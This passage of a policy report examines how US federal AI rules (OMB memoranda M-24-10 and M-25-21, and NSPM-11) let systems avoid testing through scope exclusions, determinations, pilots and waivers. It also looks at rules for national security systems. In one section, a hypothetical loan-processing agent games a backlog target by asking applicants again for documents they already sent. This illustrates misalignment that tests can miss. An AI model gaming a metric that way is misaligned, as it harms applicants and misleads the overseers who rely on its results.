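# Waivers, exclusions and chief AI officer discretion in US federal rules on high-impact AI

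## What the federal rules require and the four ways out of them

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that directly affects people. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs runs predictive models over health records to find veterans at high risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management policy to federal agencies, sets the rules for such uses. Since April 2025, those rules have been in OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It gives agencies seven duties for "high-impact" uses of AI, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

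A system can avoid those duties in four ways. It may fall outside the memorandum's scope, an official may find that it is not high-impact, or it may run as a pilot. The agency's chief AI officer, who both promotes and oversees AI there, may also waive a requirement. Which federal systems are tested depends heavily on who may make each decision and what record they must leave.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

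Congress directed OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020. OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, in March 2024 under President Biden. President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, and OMB revised its AI policies as the order directed, according to the White House (2025). OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 and rescinded M-24-10.

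The new memorandum binds every executive department and agency, including independent regulators. OMB uses a statutory definition of "agency" that excludes the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the auditor that works for Congress), the Federal Election Commission, local and territorial governments, and facilities that the government owns but contractors operate, such as weapons laboratories. The exclusion for contractor-operated facilities is not clear-cut, because the memorandum also covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf. The memorandum covers intelligence agencies in principle, but OMB exempts them from the duties on high-impact AI and only encourages them to comply.

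M-24-10 sorted risky AI into two categories. "Rights-impacting" systems were those whose output served as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on someone's civil rights, privacy or access to things like housing and credit. "Safety-impacting" systems could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to follow nine practices for both kinds, and six more for rights-impacting systems. M-25-21 has one category and seven practices. The drop in number overstates the change, since some of the old duties survive inside the new ones; independent evaluation, for instance, is now part of the impact assessment. But agencies no longer have to offer people a way to opt out of an AI-enabled decision, notify people harmed by such a decision, or test whether a system performs markedly worse for some demographic groups. The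 list of uses that OMB presumes to be risky also shrank a little. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that it no longer includes election infrastructure or the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

People who follow federal AI policy saw more continuity than the White House's announcement suggested. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the memorandum refined what agencies already had in place, and that a single category would be easier to apply because an agency has "to make one determination". The changes that matter most for testing are in the provisions that let a system out of the requirements, so comparing the headline categories misses them.

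M-25-21 still governs in autumn 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's recently revised AI directive takes its definition of high-impact AI from the memorandum, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports. Searches for newer documents may need the term "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Agencies need not reissue older texts, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, so M-25-21 keeps its original wording.

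### What makes a use high-impact

The definition turns on what an agency does with a system's output. Under OMB's wording, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for" a decision or action, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

1. the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization;
2. access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
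3. access to government services or resources of critical importance;
4. people's health and safety;
5. the safety of the public, or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, which include valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

The same model can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another. A language model that summarizes news for a press team affects none of the six, but the same model might if it ranked housing loan applications.

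Whether a use is high-impact then depends largely on the phrase "principal basis", which OMB does not define. OMB says in the memorandum that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a person sign off on the decision is not enough to take a system out of the category. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being high-impact if its output is not really a principal basis for the result. The government's personnel office used this leeway in August 2026, when it advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

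To narrow the room for argument, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure, such as traffic control;
- movements of robots or vehicles that could seriously injure someone;
- diagnosis and treatment of patients;
- identification of criminal suspects and forecasts of crime;
- risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country;
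- decisions on federal loans and benefits;
- hiring, pay and dismissal in federal jobs.

The presumption is weaker than it first appears because the text supports two readings of it. In the section on determinations, OMB describes uses in these categories as "automatically presumed" to be high-impact, but a condition at the start of the list limits it to AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action. Read literally, the presumption reaches only systems that already meet the hardest part of the definition. An official who thinks a tool merely informs a decision could then conclude that no presumption arose and that there is nothing to document. OMB probably didn't mean this, because the memorandum elsewhere requires written documentation when a use in one of the categories fails to meet the definition, and under the literal reading that requirement would rarely apply.

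All 15 categories describe purposes. None depends on how capable a system is or whether it is an agent (an AI system that uses tools, accounts or other software to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction). An agent with wide access to an agency's files is high-impact only if its use meets the definition.

### The seven minimum practices

Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency has to do seven things, which OMB calls minimum risk management practices:

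1. Test the system before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review, for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of law.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. Provide human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
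6. Give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment on the use, where appropriate, and take account of what they send in.

The impact assessment is the most detailed of the seven. It must describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, the capability of the model, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and adds comments, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. M-24-10 had a plainer rule that an agency should not use a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. M-25-21 has no such test, but it directs agencies to stop using AI when they cannot properly mitigate its risks.

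OMB states what testing must show but lets each agency choose the method. The tests and the accompanying mitigation plans must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the benefits the agency expects. OMB sets no benchmark or pass mark and does not specify the number of trials or their conditions. The 2024 text went further here too. It told agencies to match the conditions of deployment as closely as possible and to show through the results that they had sufficiently mitigated the risks and that the benefits would materialize. An agency that could not show this was not supposed to use the system.

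Agencies that buy a commercial model often cannot inspect its code, its training data or the model itself. In that case, both memoranda require the agency, in almost the same words, to test it another way. OMB gives two examples: query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. The second method leaves the vendor to test its own product. In its procurement advice, OMB recommends that agencies make sure vendors have not trained a system on the test data, which would inflate its scores, but this is not one of the seven practices.

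Lawfare reports that a later OMB memorandum on language models gives agencies somewhat more information by requiring them to ask vendors for acceptable use policies and for model or system cards. Developers use these cards to describe a model and its limits. But Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that OMB cautioned agencies against demanding sensitive technical information from vendors, and that GAO found the guidance unclear on how to evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive data.

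### Four questions for every system

Suppose a federal lending agency buys an AI agent that sorts applications for housing loans, asks applicants for missing papers and drafts a decision for a loan officer. To determine whether the agency must follow the seven practices, its officials have to answer four questions.

The first way out is to fall outside the memo's scope. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, which 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6) defines by its intelligence, military or classified function. OMB leaves those systems to other policies. The memo also excludes basic and applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency. Simple automation that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI. None of these exclusions applies to the lending agency's agent, which is ordinary civilian software in daily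 use.

Next they ask whether the use is high-impact. Decisions on federal loans are on the list of 15, so the use is presumed high-impact, at least on the more natural reading. An official can still make a determination, a written finding that the use does not meet the definition, perhaps reasoning that loan officers examine each file themselves and treat the draft as a convenience. In its memorandum, OMB specifies only "an appropriate agency official", without saying how senior. The official has to notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the finding at any time and class the use as high-impact.

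The rules loosened most here. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could take a use out of a presumed category. The officer could not delegate the decision, had to base it on a documented risk assessment of the specific system, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 moved the decision to an unspecified official and dropped the risk assessment requirement. It is also inconsistent about reporting. Under the main text, chief AI officers supply determinations to OMB "upon request", but under a table of deadlines at the end of the memorandum, agencies report them directly, every year and 30 days after significant modifications. A use outside the 15 categories needs no comparable written finding.

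If the loan agent is high-impact, the agency might still start it as a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be small and short, though OMB gives no figure for either. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who deal with the system should be able to opt in or out when possible. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-24-10 had no exemption this broad. It exempted agencies that were only evaluating a product for purchase or using a system in controlled tests. It recommended pilots, under strong monitoring, as the last stage of testing before wider release, but under M-25-21 a pilot can come before the required testing.

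The last way out is a waiver, which lets a chief AI officer excuse a specific application from one or more of the requirements. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must consult other relevant officials, may not delegate the decision, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. For the loan agent, a waiver might remove the duty to collect public comments and leave the other six practices in force.

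M-24-10, the Biden-era memo, contains the same two grounds for a waiver in the same words. It also offered an extra waiver from the duty to let people opt out, where an opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency. The texts therefore do not support Langevin's claim that this waiver standard is broader and more permissive than the one under Biden. Langevin's argument that M-25-21 as a whole gives agencies and their chief AI officers more discretion is better supported, but the added discretion comes from determinations and pilots.

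| Way out | Who decides | What someone must write down | Who is told | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | No official named | Nothing for an individual system | No one | Nothing |
| Not high-impact, though in a presumed category | "An appropriate agency official"; the chief AI officer may reverse the finding | A written determination | The chief AI officer; OMB on request, or yearly and 30 days after significant modifications, depending on the passage | A summary of the determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow |
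| Pilot | The chief AI officer | A certification, which the agency tracks centrally | No report to OMB required | No separate notice required |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who consults other officials but may not delegate | A determination resting on a system-specific risk assessment, with yearly recertification | OMB, within 30 days of granting or revoking it | A summary of the waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow |

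A waiver requires the most paperwork, and deciding that a use is out of scope requires the least. An official who wants to avoid testing therefore has some reason to look for a way out at one of the earlier questions before asking for a waiver. The limited evidence fits that expectation but doesn't prove it. Langevin compared agencies' compliance plans, most of them published in September and October 2025. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington said they expected to issue no waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration disclosed nothing about theirs. Agencies that simply meant to comply would also issue few waivers.

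Three of the four ways out involve the chief AI officer. Every agency must have one, but may give the title to an existing official with significant AI expertise, such as its chief information officer. OMB directs these officers to promote AI across the agency and advise its head. They must also set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, arrange independent reviews, oversee compliance, and keep the central record of determinations and waivers. The person who decides whether a pilot may skip the minimum practices is therefore also responsible for getting more AI into use. M-24-10 already combined these roles, but the emphasis has since shifted toward promotion. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

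The public can follow all this mainly through the use case inventory, a list of AI uses that each agency compiles at least once a year and posts in a public version. Agencies have to enter each use's stage of development, whether they built or bought it, whether it involves personal information, and, if it is high-impact, answers to further questions, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. M-24-10 required totals for uses that agencies did not list individually, including those at Defense, but M-25-21 has no such requirement. Other agencies' public inventories can also omit many uses. Of 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025, 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research and development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*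 (2026).

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB gave agencies 365 days to put the seven practices in place and document them. After 3 April 2026, an agency had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" for any high-impact use that did not comply and had neither a waiver nor pilot status. M-25-21 does not provide for the extensions of up to a year that agencies could request from OMB under M-24-10.

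For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified uses, others were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the date altogether. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

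Inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal departments, have since found gaps that the agencies' own statements would not have revealed. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* covers an audit which found that the Department of Agriculture did not implement the practices by the deadline. The auditors also could not confirm that the department's inventory was complete, because it relied on offices reporting their own uses. At the IRS, auditors examined five deployed high-impact uses that help choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments made under guidance older than M-25-21. The IRS agreed to finish the missing work by November 2026, seven months after non-compliant use was supposed to end.

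M-25-21 names no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. OMB can ask for documentation, hold what it calls periodic accountability reviews, and read the inventories. A footnote states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so if an untested system helps reject someone's loan application, that person has no claim under the memorandum itself. Other laws, including those against discrimination, still apply.

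### Misalignment and the memorandum's list of risks

Some AI failures are plain errors, such as the loan agent reading an applicant's income as $14,000 when the form shows $41,000. In misalignment, an AI system instead pursues aims, or takes actions, that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a manager tells the same agent to reduce the number of applications awaiting a decision. Applications aren't counted while the agency is waiting to hear from the applicant, so the agent starts asking people for documents they have already sent. The count falls, but nobody gets a loan any sooner. A test that only checked whether the agent read the files correctly would not detect this problem, because the agent read every file correctly.

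OMB lists seven factors that can create or worsen risk from AI, and misalignment is not among them. Four concern outputs that are inaccurate or misleading, that are unreliable, that discriminate, or that contribute to harmful or unsafe outcomes. Two concern using AI for tasks to which it is poorly suited and for decisions that people reasonably expect a human to make. The last is manipulation of the AI by an outsider. The loan agent's behavior would count as contributing to harmful outcomes once somebody had noticed it, but the list does not direct agencies to look for a system working toward the wrong goal. OMB comes closest just before the list, where it observes that risk can arise even when nobody can readily tell that a decision took place, as when an application "silently declines to take an action".

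M-24-10 did not mention misalignment in its instructions for impact assessments either, but it told agencies to assess "the possible failure modes of the AI and of the broader system", which is broad enough to include an AI agent that games its target. The corresponding passage of M-25-21 lacks that phrase. OMB still encourages agencies to identify further risks specific to their own uses, so an agency could test for misalignment under the current rules, but it could also complete all seven practices without considering it.

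## National security systems after the 2026 presidential memorandum

The loan agent is civilian software, so its agency has to consider all four ways out. If a military command ran the same model on a classified network, which counts as a national security system, its officials would only need to establish that the rules don't cover it. A separate White House framework governed AI in national security systems from October 2024 until 5 June 2026, when President Trump rescinded it and ordered officials to write a replacement. Leading AI companies have since agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, so what the replacement says matters more now than it would have in 2024.

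### Who is exempt from what

In M-25-21, OMB wrote three separate provisions for the national security agencies rather than a blanket exemption. These provisions give the Defense Department a much narrower exemption than the intelligence agencies.

The exclusion for national security systems applies regardless of which agency runs the system, whether the State Department or the Army. OMB named the Defense Department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the Director of National Intelligence's principles of AI ethics, and Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons among the policies that govern these systems instead. It did not name the White House's 2024 framework, which was in force at the time.

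Intelligence agencies are exempt as organizations from the rules on high-impact AI, even for ordinary systems such as an unclassified tool that ranks job applicants at the Central Intelligence Agency. OMB takes its list of intelligence agencies from 50 U.S.C. 3003, which also includes offices inside civilian departments. For example, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research is exempt, but the rest of the department must follow the seven practices.

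The Defense Department is exempt mostly from listing its AI uses. It may omit the inventory and leave its most important uses out of its public AI strategy. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts it from a form on which other agencies had to certify certain uses by 22 December 2025. But the department must still apply the minimum practices to its high-impact uses on ordinary systems and publish a summary of each determination and waiver. Only the parts of the department that are also intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), are exempt from those duties.

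It is not clear whether the department has published any such summaries or stated publicly that it has none, as OMB allows instead. Even a complete set would be hard to interpret, because Defense has no public inventory to compare the waivers with. Veterans Affairs does have one, so readers can see roughly what share of its high-impact uses the waivers affect.

### The statutory definition

Congress defined "national security system" in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), part of the law on federal information security. The term covers an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organization acting for it, uses or operates, if at least one of these is true:

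1. its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities;
2. it involves cryptologic activities (the making and breaking of codes) related to national security;
3. it involves command and control of military forces;
4. it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system;
5. it is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions;
6. procedures for handling classified information protect it at all times.

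On its own, the test for mission-critical systems could cover almost anything the military depends on, including the systems used to pay soldiers and ship fuel. Congress therefore excluded systems for routine administrative and business applications, and named payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples.

The carve-out for routine work limits only the mission-critical test, however. If an office moves its personnel software onto a classified network, the software meets the last test on the list. This is probably the most important feature of the definition for AI, because it puts any model on a classified network outside M-25-21, whether the model helps plan an air strike or sorts leave requests.

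The carve-out matters for unclassified systems. Suppose the Air Force runs a model on an unclassified maintenance database to forecast which aircraft parts will wear out. That is logistics, so M-25-21 probably applies, and the use might well be high-impact because people's safety depends on the parts. A model built into the same aircraft's targeting equipment is part of a weapons system and is excluded. The exclusion also removes most military systems from one of OMB's 15 presumed high-impact categories, which covers force used for "attack or active defense" where it could seriously injure people. Most military systems that fit this description will be national security systems, so agencies don't have to determine whether they are high-impact.

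The agency that owns a system makes at least the initial decision on whether it meets the definition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity directive of 12 June, requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the director of the NSA, who has government-wide duties for securing these systems. NSPM-12 does not require anyone to publish the inventory. President Trump also told the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that issues binding security rules, to set up a working group by 11 August to "deconflict" the way civilian agencies separate these systems from ordinary ones, which suggests that agencies have not been sorting them consistently.

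NSPM-12 uses the term "national security system" more broadly than OMB does. It includes systems described in 44 U.S.C. 3553(e)(2) and (3), which process Defense or intelligence information whose loss or corruption would have a debilitating effect on the mission. OMB's M-25-21 cites only 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). A Defense personnel database could therefore count as a national security system for cybersecurity but as an ordinary system under OMB's AI rules.

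An official could in theory avoid testing the AI in an ordinary system by labeling the system a national security system, but NSPM-12 would then require the agency to obey the committee's directives and keep the system at least as secure as other federal systems. It would be much easier to add an AI tool to a system that already qualifies, and an agency might do that for good operational reasons without thinking about M-25-21.

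### One model in four offices

Scope, like high-impact status, depends on how an agency uses a tool. In OMB's law enforcement example, an AI product is out of scope when an agency is investigating whether the product breaks the law, but in scope when the agency uses it to investigate somebody else.

The same thing happens with national security systems. Suppose four offices license the same language model to rank applicants for civilian jobs, and managers rely on the ranking heavily enough to make the use high-impact.

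| Where the model runs | Does M-25-21 cover it? | Do the seven practices apply? | Does the agency have to inventory it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs, ordinary personnel system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Army, ordinary personnel system | Yes | Yes | No |
| NSA, ordinary personnel system | Yes | No, though OMB encourages them | No |
| Army, classified network | No | No | No |

The model and the task are the same in every row, and so is the harm to an applicant whom the model ranks unfairly. OMB encourages agencies to share their assessments of AI performance, so the Army could learn from tests at Veterans Affairs. But the model might have access to different data and tools on the classified network, and M-25-21 does not require anyone to test it again there.

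### The framework of 2024

Until June 2026, other rules partly filled the gap shown in the last row of that table. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The aim of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* was to use AI in national security systems "while protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

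The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The framework placed a high-impact category below the prohibited uses. As in OMB's memoranda, whether a use was high-impact depended largely on whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision. But the White House described the harms in terms suited to national security, including risks to international norms and democratic values alongside risks to rights, privacy and safety. One high-impact use was identifying people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or police action. The framework dealt separately with AI uses that affect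 federal personnel.

For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess risks and expected benefits, test the system under realistic conditions, obtain an independent evaluation, train operators and monitor the system afterwards. A chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system after giving written reasons. The framework was close to a national security version of M-24-10, including the waivers. Its main weakness was that agencies applied it to themselves, largely out of public view, so outsiders had little chance to learn how well it worked.

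### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mostly aims to speed up AI adoption. In a single sentence, it "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which includes the framework. The memorandum did not delay the rescission, but the rules to replace the framework were due 90 days later.

NSPM-11 itself prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, but it has no high-impact category or set of minimum practices. Agencies' internal policies did not lapse on 5 June, since the president told agency heads to revise them after the new guidance came out. An agency that had already written the framework's practices into its own rules may therefore have kept them in the meantime.

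Under the framework, a chief AI officer who wanted to skip a test had to explain why in writing. The rescission ended the White House requirements for both the test and the explanation, so an absence of waivers for these systems after June 2026 would not indicate how much testing took place.

President Trump replaced the framework's practices with a directive that AI for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". NSPM-11 defines reliability and robustness in terms of whether a system keeps performing, including outside its intended operating conditions. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action.

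This definition of "steerable" comes closer to describing misalignment than anything in M-25-21. An AI system that pursues aims its operators never gave it is not steerable. The loan agent that asked applicants for papers they had already sent is a harder case, because it pursued the objective its manager set but found a useless way to reach it. Controllability would matter more in that case, because someone would have to notice what was happening and be able to stop it.

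However, NSPM-11 sets no test or threshold for any of these properties and names no official who must sign off before a system is used. It directs agencies to prioritize research on technologies that make AI more steerable and controllable, which suggests that the White House does not consider the problem solved.

The same passage requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps keep test results valid, because a vendor cannot quietly replace the model an agency tested with a newer version that behaves differently. But it could also delay a vendor that discovers dangerous behavior in its model and wants to shut the model off. The risk depends on how quickly the government can approve a shutdown, and NSPM-11 sets no procedure for such approvals.

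### The replacement policy and the testing methods

President Trump set deadlines for several documents that could restore some of what he rescinded:

| Document | Who prepares it | Due | What NSPM-11 provides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September 2026 | Nothing |
| Update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense | 3 September 2026 | Nothing |
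| Classified annex | Not named | 3 September 2026 | Classified |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026, for submission to the White House | Publication "where appropriate" |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Secretary of Defense, NSA director and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | Publication after review |

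All of these dates have passed. It is unclear whether the governance policy or the testing methods have been finalized, and the lack of a public text would not show that they haven't. NSPM-11 does not require OMB and the committee to publish the policy. 3 October was only the deadline for submitting the testing methods to the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director for review. A public version could come out much later, or not at all if officials decide to keep the methods classified.

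The governance policy could make a large difference. The president ordered that it include implementation and reporting requirements, and that it "maximize consistency" with rules for ordinary systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Read generously, this would give national security systems pre-deployment testing, impact assessments and monitoring for the first time since June. But consistency with M-25-21 could also mean copying its determinations, pilots and waivers. The public summaries that civilian agencies release of their determinations and waivers are the part least likely to carry over to classified work. The drafters could also use "to the extent appropriate" to leave out any of this.

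NSPM-11 does not require agencies to wait for the testing methods before adopting models. Agencies also had until 3 October to revise their procurement procedures so that they can adopt the most advanced models quickly, and the president wants those models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". An agency that met every deadline could therefore be using new models before anyone had approved a standard way to test them. NSPM-11 also proposes an AI test range for national security uses, which would help only if it is funded.

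### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The companies' models are general-purpose, so one deployment could support many tasks, from drafting emails to analyzing intelligence.

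The models may still be tested, since developers run their own evaluations before release and the Defense Department has its own approval procedures. But M-25-21 sets no minimum amount of testing for national security systems, and no public inventory shows what the models do.

NSPM-11 creates a waiver for contract terminations, not for testing, so news about "waivers" for these models can be misleading. The president directed national security agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may set up a process for exceptions where the government needs the relationship, for example for an urgent operation, sharing intelligence about threats, or testing and evaluation. Each exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must personally report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

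A contract waiver under NSPM-11 lets an agency keep buying from a company, while a waiver under M-25-21 lets it skip a safety practice. An agency could have either without the other, and the two can serve opposite purposes, since an agency might need a contract waiver to test a company's model. NSPM-11 requires risk mitigation and enhanced oversight for contract waivers but defines neither term.

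The best-known case involves Anthropic. Breaking Defense interpreted the termination order as aimed at companies that restrict how the government uses their AI, and singled out Anthropic. It also reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and that NSPM-11 would allow a waiver for it. Such a waiver would let the contract continue but would not show whether the NSA had tested the model. As an intelligence agency, the NSA would not need a waiver from M-25-21's practices. A US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

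### The argument over NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, President Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption and for dependence on single vendors. He says rival countries meanwhile fielded military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's fact sheet adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Both documents present accountability as the main safeguard, with commanders and agency heads remaining responsible at every level for keeping AI use within the law.

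In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect civil liberties but gives them little guidance on how to do so, whereas the 2024 framework gave concrete steps for protecting rights. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also extend to noncitizens in the United States.

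EPIC is right about what NSPM-11 leaves out. Holding a commander responsible is also a poor substitute for testing, because it mainly matters once something has gone wrong, and a commander can only answer for risks that somebody has found. The administration's case is weaker because neither document names a system that the framework delayed or a practice that caused the delay.

But EPIC published its criticism on 9 June, four days after the president signed the memorandum, and did not discuss the governance policy he had ordered. If that policy restores minimum practices, the gap EPIC described will have lasted a few months. The wording about citizens is a smaller problem than EPIC suggests, since the same passage requires compliance with the Constitution, but it could affect whose privacy an agency considers.

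Other outside reactions were more favorable. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Giovanni Rocco welcomed the updates to military AI policy and the plans to bring in technical staff. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written by two foreign policy think tank fellows and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a mixed assessment and proposed steps for Congress.

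### The controls that remain

Several other rules still apply to AI in national security systems, though most are narrower than the framework was. NSPM-12 requires strong cybersecurity, which helps keep intruders out of a system but does little to show whether the AI behaves as intended. Homeland Security's AI directive also covers the department's national security systems, MeriTalk reports.

A newer Pentagon instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, covers software that AI helps to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules would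 help catch a coding model that inserted something harmful, whether by mistake or otherwise, but they don't cover models that analyze intelligence or recommend targets.

For weapons, the main control is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update that was due on 3 September. The definitions may be part of the difficulty. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that they need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous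 weapons" means. The directive does not cover AI agents that do staff work on a classified network and never control a weapon.

The Pentagon's broader guidance on responsible AI does cover these systems, but it is weaker. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes a GAO report of 14 October 2026 on how well this guidance works. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon is building with AI. The projects included systems that identify targets and process surveillance.

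Most of the 10 officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring yet. Still, monitoring is one of the basic duties under M-25-21, and these officials were developing the kind of system that its national security exclusion covers.

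Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told reporters that officials understand the tenets to be important, but that they are not rules because they are in a memo rather than a department instruction. The Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff about the tenets, received authority in 2023 to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

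## Research and pilot uses at NASA, the national laboratories and Veterans Affairs

National security systems fall outside M-25-21 because of the missions they serve or the secrets they hold. A civilian science agency is more likely to avoid testing because it uses the AI for research, which OMB excludes, or because the project is a pilot, which OMB exempts from the seven practices. The Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories may also be outside the rules because contractors run most of them. A project's stage also mattered at the April 2026 deadline, when some agencies moved systems back to development or retired them.

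### The research exclusion

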